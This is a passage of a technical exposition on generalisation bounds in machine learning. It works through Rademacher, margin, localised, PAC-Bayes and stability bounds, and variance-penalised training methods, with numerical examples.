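For the logistic loss with W = 10, X = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the Lipschitz constant is 1 and the complexity is at most 10/100 = 0.10, so the class term is 0.20. Scores lie between −10 and 10, so the loss has range M = 10 and the confidence term is 10 × 0.0122 = 0.12. With probability 0.95, the expected loss of every classifier in the class is therefore at most 0.32 above its empirical loss. *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction* (Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari) gives the same formula as part of a more general result for linear classes.

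The limit 0.32 is nearly half of 0.693, the logistic loss at score zero. Both terms are proportional to W, so a smaller class has a smaller limit, but it may fit the data worse. With W = 1 the limit is only 0.032, but no score exceeds 1, so the empirical loss cannot be below 0.313. Even if the data allowed every training score to reach its maximum, the smallest bound on the expected loss would be 0.142, at W = 3.4. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) make the general point in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that a small class guarantees that training and test performance are close, but not that either is good.

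Sutherland shows that the expected loss of the empirical minimiser f̂ exceeds that of f°, the best classifier in the class, by at most 2LWX/√n on average, which is 0.20 here. The University of Würzburg's *Generalization bounds* gives 4LWX/√n, or 0.40, because it bounds the excess by twice the largest gap. Sutherland gets the smaller bound by applying the class term only to f̂, because f° is a fixed classifier.

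A bound that holds with probability 0.95 also needs a confidence term for each of f̂ and f°, which brings the limit on the excess to 0.47. In the theorem by Li and colleagues, the corresponding sum for this class is 0.49 plus a variance term. Their conclusion about the empirical minimiser is therefore true for this class, loss and δ, although the proof is invalid. The theorem uses 2LB, twice the true range of the logistic loss, and this overestimate happens to make up for the missing class term.

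### Margin bounds on the error rate

A bound on the logistic loss gives only a weak bound on the error rate. Suppose a trained classifier has a margin of at least 5 on every training example. Its empirical loss is at most 0.007, so its expected loss is at most 0.33. Dividing by ln 2 gives an error rate of at most 47%, barely better than guessing.

The 0-1 loss has no Lipschitz constant, so the contraction lemma does not apply to it directly. The usual solution is a ramp loss, which is 1 for margins of zero or less, falls in a straight line to 0 at a chosen margin ρ, and stays at 0 beyond it. It is never below the 0-1 loss, its range is 1 and its Lipschitz constant is 1/ρ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is therefore at most the average ramp loss on the sample plus

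2WX/(ρ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With ρ = 5, the average ramp loss of the classifier in the example is zero, and its error rate is at most 0.04 + 0.012 = 5.2%. The improvement comes from the smaller slope and the much smaller range.

We have to fix ρ before seeing the sample. Kakade and colleagues give a version that holds for all ρ at once. It doubles the class term, adds a small term, and replaces the average ramp loss with the fraction of examples whose margin is below ρ. In the example, it bounds the error rate by 10.3%.

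### How much each step loses

Symmetrisation is tight up to a constant factor. For a class of functions with values between −1 and 1 that contains −f whenever it contains f, Awasthi and colleagues quote the two-sided result

½·(Rad(F) − 1/√n) ≤ E[largest gap] ≤ 2·Rad(F).

If Rad(F) is 0.10 and n is 10,000, the mean of the largest gap lies between 0.045 and 0.20. So if the complexity does not shrink with n, neither does this mean. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2024) calls the lower bound a desymmetrisation inequality. The lower bound is uninformative for the linear class when all scores lie between −1 and 1, because the complexity is then at most 1/√n.

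Jensen's step for the linear class loses at most a factor of √2, as Awasthi and colleagues also prove. It loses nothing if the inputs are orthogonal, because the length of v is the same for every choice of signs. Replacing the mean squared length of the inputs with X² can lose more. If the root mean square length is 0.5 and only a few inputs have length 1, keeping the mean squared length instead of X² reduces the class term in the logistic example from 0.20 to 0.10.

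An extreme case shows the slack from all the steps together. Suppose there are a trillion equally likely inputs, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another, each with a fixed label, and keep W = 10 and n = 10,000. A weight vector of length 10 can give every training example a margin of 0.1, and it gives practically every new input a score of zero. The empirical logistic loss is then 0.644 and the expected loss 0.693, which is the largest difference for any classifier in the class. The table starts from this true difference and shows the value after each step of the bound, then does the same for the hinge loss.

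| Quantity | Logistic loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| True mean of G⁺ | 0.049 | 0.10 |
| After symmetrisation | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| After the contraction lemma | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After Jensen's inequality | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| With the confidence term, δ = 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

The contraction lemma doubles the logistic figure because it uses the steepest slope, 1, while the slope near margin zero is only 1/2. The hinge loss has slope 1 there, so the lemma does not increase its figure. The class term has the correct rate of 1/√n for both losses, but is too large by a factor of 4 for the logistic loss and 2 for the hinge loss.

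Contraction can make the bound loose by more than a constant factor when the loss is flat near its minimum. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) observes that the 1/√n rate is tight for Lipschitz losses such as the hinge loss but often loose for the square loss.

An online learning algorithm updates its weights after each example. For a convex loss, its average loss exceeds that of the best fixed classifier in the class by at most LWX/√n, or 0.10 in the logistic example. Kakade and colleagues' class term is twice this bound, a difference they attribute essentially to symmetrisation.

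The confidence term can be entirely slack. In the example with a trillion inputs, G⁺ is almost exactly 0.049 in practically every sample, but McDiarmid's inequality still adds 0.12 to allow for chance. The classifier that attains G⁺ has almost the same loss on every new input, with a standard deviation of about 0.000005. Its gap is about 10,000 times that standard deviation, so a small loss variance does not by itself prevent a large gap after training. To use the variance for a whole class, a bound has to combine it with a measure of complexity. *Local Rademacher Complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2005) does this by measuring complexity only over functions with small empirical error.

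## Bounds over a whole class that depend on variance

The simplest way to combine variance with complexity is to apply the union bound to the empirical Bernstein bound. Maurer and Pontil do this for a finite class of m classifiers. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ √(2V_n(f)·ln(2m/δ)/n) + 7M·ln(2m/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The bound holds for whichever classifier training selects and depends on that classifier's sample variance, whereas the theorem by Li and colleagues depends on the largest σ(f) in the class.

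Suppose the class has a million classifiers, with the 0-1 loss, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. If the trained classifier makes 100 errors on the sample, the variance-dependent bound on the gap between its true and sample error is 0.0100, compared with 0.0290 from the one-sided Hoeffding inequality with a union bound. If it makes 5,000 errors, the variance-dependent bound is 0.0337, which is worse than Hoeffding's 0.0290.

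The logarithm also multiplies the range term, so a low variance does not make the bound small when the class is huge. For the linear classifier with 1,000 weights stored as 32-bit numbers, the range term alone is 5.2, even if every observed loss is the same.

### Counting loss patterns in an infinite class

Many classifiers in an infinite class have almost the same losses on any given sample, so a bound can count them as one. Each classifier produces a list of n losses on a sample of n examples. The growth function N(ε, n) is the smallest number of lists needed for every classifier's list to be within ε of at least one of them at every example, for the sample that requires the most lists.

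Let K = 10·N(1/n, 2n). For losses between 0 and 1 and n ≥ 16, Maurer and Pontil prove that with probability at least 1 − δ every f in the class satisfies

R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ √(18V_n(f)·ln(K/δ)/n) + 15·ln(K/δ)/(n − 1).

The growth function counts patterns on 2n examples because the proof, like symmetrisation, adds a ghost sample of n more examples. Apart from the logarithm, the variance term is three times as large as for a finite class.

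One example is the class of classifiers that predict +1 when a single measured quantity exceeds some threshold. Thresholds can split 2n distinct values in 2n + 1 ways, so K = 10(2n + 1), which is 200,010 at n = 10,000. For an observed error rate of 1% and δ = 0.05, the variance bound is 0.039. The Rademacher bound is smaller, at 0.028, which is the sum of the class's Rademacher complexity, about 0.016, and McDiarmid's confidence term, 0.012. With 100,000 examples, the variance bound is smaller, at 0.0082 against 0.0089.

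Maurer and Pontil note that the growth function is also manageable for much richer classes. For bounded linear functions in the infinite-dimensional reproducing kernel Hilbert space of a Gaussian kernel, ln N(1/n, 2n) grows no faster than (ln n)^1.5.

### The largest variance on a cover

Hirose, Irobe and Kanamori (2026), in *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite*, bound the excess risk of the empirical minimiser with a cover of the class. A cover is a finite set of functions such that every member of the class has scores within ν of one of them on all inputs. Let N(ν) be the size of the smallest cover, and let S be the largest variance of the empirical loss among its members. In the case of ordinary labelled data, with k classes represented in their true proportions and a loss between 0 and M, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ

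R(f̂) − R(f°) ≤ 4Lν + √(8S·ln(2N(ν)/δ)) + 4kM·ln(2N(ν)/δ)/(3n).

As in the earlier argument, the excess risk is at most the gap of f̂ plus the gap of f°. Replacing a classifier with its nearest neighbour in the cover changes its expected loss and its empirical loss by at most Lν each, so doing this for both classifiers adds at most 4Lν. Bernstein's inequality and a union bound over the cover give the other two terms. The covering step requires a Lipschitz loss, so that classifiers with close scores also have close losses.

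If the examples are independent, S equals σ²/n for the cover member with the largest per-example variance, so it already contains the factor 1/n. The variance term in the theorem by Li and colleagues is 2·max σ(f)/√n. The valid version is √(2·ln(2N(ν)/δ)) times as large, or 5.9 times for a cover of a million functions at δ = 0.05.

The result supports a version of their conclusion. Lowering the variance of the empirical loss lowers the bound on the excess risk, provided that the variance falls for every function in the cover. For example, with two classes, a million classifiers, n = 10,000 and a Lipschitz loss between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.016 if every classifier has σ² = 0.0099, but it rises to 0.064 if even one has σ² = 0.25.

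### Talagrand's inequality for the largest gap

The Rademacher bound adds McDiarmid's confidence term to the mean of G⁺, the largest value of R(f) − R̂(f) in the class. Michel Talagrand found an inequality that does for such suprema what Bernstein's inequality does for averages. Bartlett and colleagues use a later version by Olivier Bousquet, which has better constants. If no classifier in the class has a per-example variance above σ²_max, then with probability at least 1 − δ

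G⁺ ≤ E[G⁺] + √(2·(σ²_max + 2M·E[G⁺])·ln(1/δ)/n) + M·ln(1/δ)/(3n).

McDiarmid's term, M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), equals the square root here with σ²_max + 2M·E[G⁺] replaced by M²/4. Talagrand's inequality therefore helps only if every variance in the class is well below M²/4, the largest possible value, and E[G⁺] is small compared with M. The table compares what each inequality adds to E[G⁺] at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

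| Class | M | σ²_max | E[G⁺] | McDiarmid | Talagrand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, all classifiers accurate | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.0122 | 0.0043 |
| Rich, all classifiers accurate | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.10 | 0.0122 | 0.0113 |
| Small, with one guessing classifier | 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0122 | 0.0128 |
| Linear, on a trillion orthogonal inputs | 10 | almost 0 | 0.049 | 0.122 | 0.025 |

The last row is the earlier logistic example, in which G⁺ is practically the same in every sample. McDiarmid's inequality allows for more variation in G⁺ than there is, and Talagrand's inequality removes four fifths of the excess.

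The inequality does not change E[G⁺], which is the larger part of the bound for rich classes. Bartlett and colleagues remark that applying the inequality to a whole class is pointless when only the trivial bound on the variance is available. It becomes useful for subsets in which every function has a small variance.

### Localisation and the variance of the excess loss

Training rarely returns a very poor classifier, so a bound need not allow for the fluctuations of all the poor ones. Localisation measures complexity only near f°, the best classifier in the class. Its central quantity is the excess loss, the difference between the losses of f and f° on the same example. The expected value of this difference is R(f) − R(f°). The Bernstein condition requires its variance to be small whenever its mean is small:

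Var(ℓ_f − ℓ_f°) ≤ B·(R(f) − R(f°)) for every f in the class,

where ℓ_f is the loss of f on a random example and B is a constant.

Label noise shows why the condition concerns the excess loss rather than the loss. Suppose f° gives the correct label for every message, but a random 10% of the labels in the data are wrong. The error rate of f° is then 0.1 and its loss has variance 0.09, however much data we collect.

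Suppose a classifier f disagrees with f° on a fraction D of messages. Where the two agree, they have the same loss, so the label noise cancels. Where they disagree, the excess loss is +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. Its mean over all messages is 0.8D, and its variance is at most the mean of its square, which is D, so the Bernstein condition holds with B = 1/0.8 = 1.25. If f disagrees with f° on 1% of messages, the variance of the excess loss is about 0.01, while each classifier's own loss has a variance of at least 0.09.

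For a finite class, Bernstein's inequality turns this into a bound on the excess risk. Write E for R(f̂) − R(f°) and apply the inequality to the excess loss of every classifier, with a union bound. The average excess loss of f̂ on the sample is at most zero, because f̂ has the lowest empirical loss. With the 0-1 loss, the excess loss is never more than 2 below its mean, so with probability at least 1 − δ

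E ≤ √(2B·E·ln(m/δ)/n) + 2·ln(m/δ)/(3n).

E appears on both sides, and solving for it gives

E ≤ (2B + 4/3)·ln(m/δ)/n.

The square root has disappeared because the variance shrinks along with the excess risk. The table gives limits on E for a million classifiers with 10% label noise at δ = 0.05. The last row comes from solving the inequality for E exactly.

| Method | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
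| Hoeffding, range of the loss | 0.043 | 0.0043 |
| Bernstein, variance of the loss | 0.029 | 0.0026 |
| Bernstein, variance of the excess loss | 0.0062 | 0.00006 |

With 100 times as much data, the limits in the first two rows are roughly 10 times smaller, and the limit in the last row is 100 times smaller.

The fast rate applies only to the gap between the error rates of f̂ and f°, the best classifier in the class. With a million examples, the empirical error rate of f° still has a standard deviation of 0.0003, five times the limit on E. We can therefore bound the gap much more tightly than we can estimate either error rate.

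Bartlett and colleagues also analyse the loss itself. Its variance is at most M·R(f), so the Bernstein condition holds with R(f) in place of the excess risk. The resulting bound on the excess risk contains √R(f°), so it shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, unless some classifier in the class has almost no loss. They add that no method can improve on this rate without further assumptions.

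The value of B determines whether the fast rate matters in practice. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong, B is 1/(1 − 2η), which is 50 at η = 0.49. The bound on E then exceeds 0.16 at n = 10,000, although no classifier can be worse than f° by more than 0.02.

*PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality* (Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj, 2019) defines a weaker condition, in which the mean square of the excess loss is at most B times the excess risk raised to a power β between 0 and 1. Every bounded loss satisfies it with β = 0, and the noisy labels above satisfy it with β = 1. Replacing E with E^β under the square root and solving again gives a rate of n^(−1/(2−β)), which is 1/√n at β = 0, n^(−2/3) at β = 1/2 and 1/n at β = 1.

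### Infinite classes and the fixed point

In an infinite class, the local Rademacher complexity replaces ln m. Bartlett and colleagues compute it only over functions within a radius r of f°, which limits the variance of the excess loss. A large radius includes too many functions, and a small one might exclude f̂. The right choice is the fixed point r\*, where a constant times the local complexity equals the radius.

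One example is regression with the squared loss and linear functions w·x, where w has length at most 1/2. The inputs have length 1 and spread evenly over 10 directions, and the prediction error never exceeds 1. The class is convex, so the mean squared distance between f and f° is at most the excess risk, which gives the Bernstein condition. The local complexity at radius r, including its constant, is at most √(20r/n). Setting this equal to r gives r\* = 20/n, which has no square root for the same reason as in the finite class.

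The proof scales down every excess loss whose variance bound exceeds r until the bound is at most r, applies Talagrand's inequality to the rescaled functions, and then reverses the scaling. Reversing it multiplies the error by a factor proportional to the variance bound, and under the Bernstein condition the resulting error is at most a fraction of the excess risk.

The constants are large. In the regression example, the theorem limits the excess risk to 705·r\* + 49·ln(1/δ)/n. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 this is 1.42, which is useless because the loss never exceeds 1. The ordinary Rademacher bound is 0.047, and the localised bound becomes smaller only beyond about nine million examples. Bartlett and colleagues attribute the 705 to a limitation of their proof and note that a loss class with a more convenient shape would have given 7. If 7 replaced 705 and the other constant stayed the same,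 the localised bound would be smaller from about 3,700 examples.

For kernel methods, the fixed point depends on how quickly the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix decay. This matrix holds the kernel's value for every pair of training inputs, so one can compute its eigenvalues from the sample. The fixed point is at most of order 1/√n, and it is of order (ln n)/n if the eigenvalues decay exponentially. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (Xia and Klusowski, 2026) uses localisation for data in which one class is rare and synthetic examples make up the shortfall. When the loss is Lipschitz and strongly convex, localisation tightens the paper's bounds on how far the trained function is from the ideal one.

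### PAC-Bayes bounds

The union bound is loose when many classifiers are similar. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by bounding the average loss of a distribution over classifiers. Before seeing the sample, we choose a prior distribution π over the class. Training then produces another distribution ρ, and for each prediction we draw a classifier at random from ρ. R(ρ), R̂(ρ) and V_n(ρ) denote the averages of R(f), R̂(f) and V_n(f) over ρ.

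The complexity term is the relative entropy KL(ρ‖π), the average of ln(ρ(f)/π(f)) over classifiers f drawn from ρ. If π is uniform over m classifiers and ρ always picks the same one, the term equals ln m, as in the union bound. If ρ picks uniformly from 1,000 similar classifiers, the term falls to ln(m/1,000).

Jensen's inequality provides the main step. For any function g of the classifier,

E_ρ[g] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[e^g].

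The prior does not depend on the sample, so by Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, E_π[e^g] is at most its mean over all samples divided by δ. This event does not depend on ρ, so the resulting bound holds for every ρ at once, including the one that training produces. If g is a multiple of R(f) − R̂(f) minus a suitable variance term, the exponential bound from the proof of Bernstein's inequality limits the mean of E_π[e^g].

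Tolstikhin and Seldin, in *PAC-Bayes-Empirical-Bernstein Inequality*, apply this step twice. They first bound the average true variance by V_n(ρ) plus correction terms, using the self-bounding property of the sample variance from Maurer and Pontil's proof. Then they insert the result, V̄, into a PAC-Bayes version of Bernstein's inequality. For losses between 0 and 1, the main term of their bound on R(ρ) − R̂(ρ) is

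(1 + c)·√((e − 2)·V̄·(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2k/δ))/n).

Here c is a constant slightly above 1 and k is a known number that grows like ln n. The bound includes k because the best value of the parameter t in Chernoff's method depends on ρ, so the proof uses a grid of values for t.

They compare this with the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, whose main term contains the empirical loss R̂(ρ) in place of the variance. Their bound can be tighter if V_n(ρ) is below about 0.7·R̂(ρ). Suppose n = 10,000, δ = 0.05, c = 1.15, the relative entropy is 18 and the average loss is 0.3. If the losses are all close to 0.3, with V_n(ρ) = 0.01, the variance bound on the gap is 0.014 and the kl bound is 0.034. Under the 0-1 loss, an average loss of 0.3 means a variance of about 0.21, so the variance bound rises to 0.045 and is looser than the kl bound.

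Tolstikhin and Seldin tested the bounds on synthetic regression problems with two to six input dimensions. The prior was uniform over a ball of weight vectors with radius 0.5, and ρ was uniform over a ball of radius 0.05 around the trained weights. The variance bound was tighter for samples of about 1,000 examples or more. The relative entropy in this set-up is d·ln 10 for d weights, which is 14 for six weights and 2,303 for 1,000.

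### Removing label noise from the PAC-Bayes bound

Under the 0-1 loss with noisy labels, neither the average loss nor its variance ever becomes small, so the complexity term keeps shrinking only like 1/√n. Mhammedi and colleagues remove this limitation by subtracting a reference loss, as localisation does. They split the sample into halves and train a reference classifier on each. For every example i, let h be the reference trained on the half that does not contain i. Their bound replaces V_n(ρ) with

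V = (1/n)·Σ (ℓᵢ(f) − ℓᵢ(h))², averaged over f drawn from ρ.

V is small whenever the reference classifiers make nearly the same errors as the final ones, even if all of them make many errors. A stable training method is therefore enough to keep V small. The bound also includes a separate term, generally of order 1/√n, for the loss of the reference classifiers. This term does not contain the relative entropy, so it does not grow with the size of the model.

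Mhammedi and colleagues trained logistic regression on public data sets and compared their bound with Maurer's version of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. The table gives limits on the error rate at δ = 0.05 for five of the eight data sets.

| Data set | n | Test error | PAC-Bayes-kl | Mhammedi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 244 | 0.272 | 0.411 | 0.521 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 766 | 0.046 | 0.216 | 0.191 |
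| Spambase | 3,680 | 0.173 | 0.312 | 0.293 |
| Mushroom | 6,500 | 0.002 | 0.055 | 0.018 |
| Adult | 24,130 | 0.168 | 0.234 | 0.195 |

The new bound does worse on the smallest data set, where classifiers trained on half the data differ too much from the final one. Part of its advantage on the other data sets may come from the priors, which Mhammedi and colleagues centre on classifiers trained on half the sample. They report that these priors also substantially improve the older bounds.

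### Losses with only a finite variance

The PAC-Bayes bounds above assume a bounded loss. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for unbounded losses with finite variance resembled Chebyshev's inequality. One of them bounds R(ρ) − R̂(ρ) by σ·√((χ² + 1)/(nδ)), where σ² is an upper bound on the variance of every classifier's loss and χ² is another measure of how far ρ is from π. If ρ equals π, χ² is zero and the formula reduces to Chebyshev's bound.

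Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024), in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, replace 1/δ with ln(1/δ) and χ² with the relative entropy. For non-negative losses, their bound has the form

R(ρ) ≤ (a·R̂(ρ) + 2σ√C)/(1 − 2√C),

where a is a constant above 1. C is proportional to (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n, apart from constants and a term that grows like ln n. The proof cuts each loss off at a threshold, applies a bound for bounded losses to what remains, and uses the finite second moment to limit the contribution from above the threshold.

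With σ = 1, an average empirical loss of 0.025, n = 10,000, δ = 0.025 and χ² = 200, the best of three older upper bounds on R(ρ) is 0.26, and the new one is 0.17. At δ = 0.0001, the best older bound is 3.8 and the new one is 0.19.

The factor a in front of R̂(ρ) is a drawback when the empirical loss is large. In these figures a is 1.58, so the bound would stay 58% above the empirical loss even with an unlimited sample. Moving a closer to 1 makes C larger. Applying the bound also requires knowing σ in advance.

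If a higher moment of order p is finite, the same method gives an error term that shrinks like n^(−(p−1)/p). This rate is 1/√n at p = 2 and approaches 1/n as p grows. The bound again multiplies the empirical loss by a factor above 1.

### Algorithmic stability

The stability approach bounds the gap of a trained classifier without measuring the class at all. It looks at how much the output of the learning algorithm depends on any one training example. An algorithm is uniformly γ-stable if replacing one training example changes the loss of the trained classifier on every possible new example by at most γ. *Algorithmic Stability I* proves that for a deterministic γ-stable algorithm, a loss between 0 and M and δ of at most 1/e, with probability at least 1 − δ

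|R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)| ≤ C·(γ·ln(1/δ) + σ(f̂)·√(ln(1/δ)/n) + M·ln(1/δ)/n),

where C is a universal constant. The variance here is the per-example variance of the trained classifier itself, so a training method that lowers it also lowers the bound, provided that γ does not rise.

The counterexample to the theorem by Li and colleagues shows why γ is necessary. Its memorising function has zero loss variance on new data, but replacing a training example changes the hinge loss at that input from 0 to 2. So γ = 2, the full range of the loss, and the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

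The proof splits the loss of the trained classifier into two parts. The first is its average over all possible training samples, which is a fixed function, so Bernstein's inequality applies to it. The second is the deviation of the actual loss from that average. This deviation depends on the sample, but stability keeps it small. The main difficulty with the second part is to bound the sum of n dependent terms without losing a factor that grows with n.

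Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced uniform stability in 2002, and their bound loses a factor of √n. Vitaly Feldman and Jan Vondrák improved the bound in 2018, and Bousquet and co-authors reduced the factor to ln n in 2020. The table compares the stability terms at n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and M = 1, without universal constants.

| Bound | Stability term | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
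| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | γ·√(n·ln(1/δ)) | 1.73 | 0.017 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √(Mγ·ln(1/δ)) | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| Bousquet and co-authors, 2020 | γ·ln n·ln(1/δ) | 0.28 | 0.0028 |
| *Algorithmic Stability I*, 2026 | γ·ln(1/δ) | 0.030 | 0.0003 |

The omitted constants matter at this sample size. Keeping the explicit constants from the 2026 proof gives a stability term of about 250γ at δ = 0.05. This is 0.025 for γ = 0.0001 and exceeds the range of the loss for γ = 0.01.

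Since σ²(f̂) is at most R(f̂)·(M − R(f̂)), the whole bound is of order 1/n when both γ and the expected loss are of order 1/n. Without a small variance, the 1/√n term cannot be removed. *Algorithmic Stability I* constructs a stable algorithm whose gap matches the worst-case bound up to a constant factor.

The variance of the excess loss matters again for the excess risk. Under the Bernstein condition, *Algorithmic Stability I* bounds the excess risk of an empirical minimiser by a constant times (γ + (M + B)/n)·ln(1/δ). The most familiar stable algorithms minimise a loss that is Lipschitz and λ-strongly convex in the weights, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as a parabola with second derivative λ. If L_w is the Lipschitz constant in the weights, the excess risk is of order L_w²·ln(1/δ)/(λn), regardless of the number of weights.

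## Training methods that lower the variance of the loss

For a fixed classifier f, the variance of the empirical loss is σ²(f)/n, where σ²(f) is the per-example variance of the loss. Training can try to lower this variance by favouring classifiers with small σ²(f), which changes the objective, or by keeping the expected loss as the objective and estimating it with less noise than a plain average of n losses.

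### Sample variance penalisation

Empirical risk minimisation chooses the classifier with the smallest empirical loss. Maurer and Pontil propose a different objective, sample variance penalisation, which minimises

R̂(f) + λ·√(V_n(f)/n),

where λ ≥ 0 is a parameter and λ = 0 gives back empirical risk minimisation. The penalty comes from their empirical Bernstein bound. For a class of m classifiers and a loss between 0 and 1, setting λ = √(2·ln(2m/δ)) makes the objective equal to the bound on R(f), apart from a term that is the same for every f. For a million classifiers at δ = 0.05, this λ is 5.9.

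Their bound on the excess risk follows in two steps. The chosen classifier f̂ minimises the objective, so its bound is at most that of f°, the best classifier in the class. And f° is fixed, so its empirical loss and sample variance are close to their expected values. With a million classifiers, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this argument limits the excess risk to

0.0062 + 0.090·σ(f°).

Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.043 for empirical risk minimisation, so the variance-based bound is smaller whenever σ(f°) is below about 0.41. If f° has the same loss on every example, the variance-based bound shrinks like 1/n. With a million examples it is 0.00006, compared with 0.0043 from Hoeffding's inequality. Maurer and Pontil also prove a version for infinite classes, with larger constants.

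Under the 0-1 loss, V_n(f) is R̂(f)·(1 − R̂(f)) times n/(n − 1), which increases with the error rate R̂(f) when that rate is below 50%. Among such classifiers, the one with the fewest errors therefore also has the smallest penalty, and both methods pick it. The penalty can change the choice only if the loss takes more than two values.

### An example with two classifiers

Maurer and Pontil illustrate the advantage with a class of two forecasters that predict a yes-or-no event. The loss is the absolute difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Forecaster A always answers 50%, so its loss is always 1/2. Forecaster B always answers 0% or 100% and is wrong with probability 1/2 + ε, so its expected loss is slightly higher.

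Empirical risk minimisation picks B whenever B is right on more than half the training examples. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, this happens in about 2.3% of samples. Sample variance penalisation with λ = 2.5 picks B only if its empirical loss is below 0.4875, which happens in about 3 in a million samples.

Maurer and Pontil conclude that the excess risk of empirical risk minimisation cannot shrink faster than 1/√n, while that of sample variance penalisation, their method, shrinks like 1/n. The 1/√n rate is a worst case over ε. For any fixed ε, the probability of picking B falls exponentially with n, but for each n some ε is hard to detect. At the worst ε, the mean excess risk of empirical risk minimisation is about 0.085/√n. With λ fixed at 2.5, sample variance penalisation has the same 1/√n rate, with a constant about 220 times smaller. Its 1/n guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, for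 a λ that depends on δ.

They also ran an experiment with 500 classifiers. The loss of each is either a − b or a + b, with equal probability. They drew the mean a at random between 1/4 and 3/4 and the standard deviation b between 0 and 1/4. For sample sizes from 10 to 500, they compared λ = 2.5 with λ = 0 and averaged the results over 10,000 random sets of classifiers.

The penalty consistently reduced the excess risk. By a normal approximation, the average excess risk at n = 100 is about 0.009 without the penalty and 0.004 with it. Empirical risk minimisation does worse because the smallest of the 500 average losses often belongs to a classifier with a large b whose average happened to be low on that sample. But the best classifier has an expected loss of about 0.25, so the penalty lowers the total loss by only about 2%. Maurer and Pontil call the advantage small.

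### When the penalty hurts

The penalty does harm if the better classifiers have larger variance. Suppose forecaster B is now wrong with probability 0.49, so it is better than A. With n = 10,000, empirical risk minimisation still picks A in 2.3% of samples. With λ = 2.5, the penalised method picks B only if B's empirical loss is below 0.4875, so it wrongly picks A in about 69% of samples. Maurer and Pontil recognise this weakness but consider the situation somewhat unnatural.

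They expect the method to help when the best classifiers have a substantial expected loss but a very small variance. If the best expected loss is close to zero, the variance of the loss is small anyway, and empirical risk minimisation does just as well. They argue that a substantial expected loss with a small variance is common when the noise comes from many independent sources, because the loss then stays close to its mean. In classification with noisy labels, however, the noise alone gives the 0-1 loss of even the best classifier a substantial variance.

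The penalty can also favour a classifier that is worse on every example. Take two training examples and a model with a single weight w. The loss on the first example is always 1, and the loss on the second is |w|. The objective is

(1 + |w|)/2 + λ·|1 − |w||/2.

With λ = 2, the training objective equals 1.5 at w = 0 and 1 at w = 1 and w = −1. Minimising it therefore gives w = 1, where both losses are 1, rather than w = 0, where they are 1 and 0. This lowers the variance by raising the smaller loss from 0 to 1.

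The same example shows a computational problem. Both losses are convex in w, but the objective has two separate minima, so gradient-based training can stop in the wrong one. Maurer and Pontil called the lack of an efficient implementation perhaps the most pressing open issue.

### A convex version

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, replace the variance penalty with a convex surrogate based on distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the distribution, among those close to the data, that gives the highest loss. They give the n examples weights p₁, …, pₙ that add up to 1, and minimise the largest weighted average loss over all weights close to 1/n.

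To see the connection with the variance, write pᵢ = 1/n + qᵢ, where the qᵢ sum to zero, and require that the sum of the qᵢ² is at most λ²/(n(n − 1)). The weighted average loss is then

Σ pᵢℓᵢ = R̂(f) + Σ qᵢ(ℓᵢ − R̂(f)).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the last sum by √(Σ qᵢ²) · √(Σ (ℓᵢ − R̂(f))²). The squared deviations add up to (n − 1)·V_n(f), so this product equals λ·√(V_n(f)/n). The sum reaches this bound when each qᵢ is proportional to ℓᵢ − R̂(f), provided no weight becomes negative. In that case, the largest weighted average equals Maurer and Pontil's objective.

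In the running example, with 100 errors in 10,000 and λ = 2.5, the least favourable weights give each error about 25% more weight and each correct prediction 0.25% less. The weighted error rate is 0.0125, the same as the penalised objective.

If the formula would make some weights negative, the constraint pᵢ ≥ 0 keeps the maximum below the penalised objective. The constraint also makes the problem convex, because a weighted average of convex losses with fixed non-negative weights is convex, and so is the maximum of convex functions. In the example with losses 1 and |w| and λ = 2, the least favourable weights put all the weight on the larger loss. The objective becomes max(1, |w|), which no longer favours w = 1 over w = 0.

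Duchi and Namkoong prove that their procedure converges faster than empirical risk minimisation in some scenarios, and they report better test performance on several classification problems.

A variance penalty can also do harm because it gives extra weight to the examples with the largest losses, some of which may be mislabelled. Suppose the average hinge loss is 0.1, its standard deviation is 0.5, and a mislabelled message has a loss of 3. With λ = 2.5, that message gets 15% more weight than it would without the penalty if n = 10,000, and 145% more if n = 100. A penalty strong enough to matter in a small sample can therefore make the model fit wrong labels more closely.

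### Boosting with a variance penalty

Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted sum of weak learners, simple rules that each do slightly better than guessing. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, minimises the average exponential loss. Each round gives every example a weight proportional to its current loss and trains the next weak learner on the weighted examples. Shivaswamy and Jebara (2010), in *Empirical Bernstein Boosting*, added a variance penalty to this procedure. Apart from a constant factor, their algorithm, EBBoost, minimises

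R̂(f)² + λ·(average of the squared losses − R̂(f)²),

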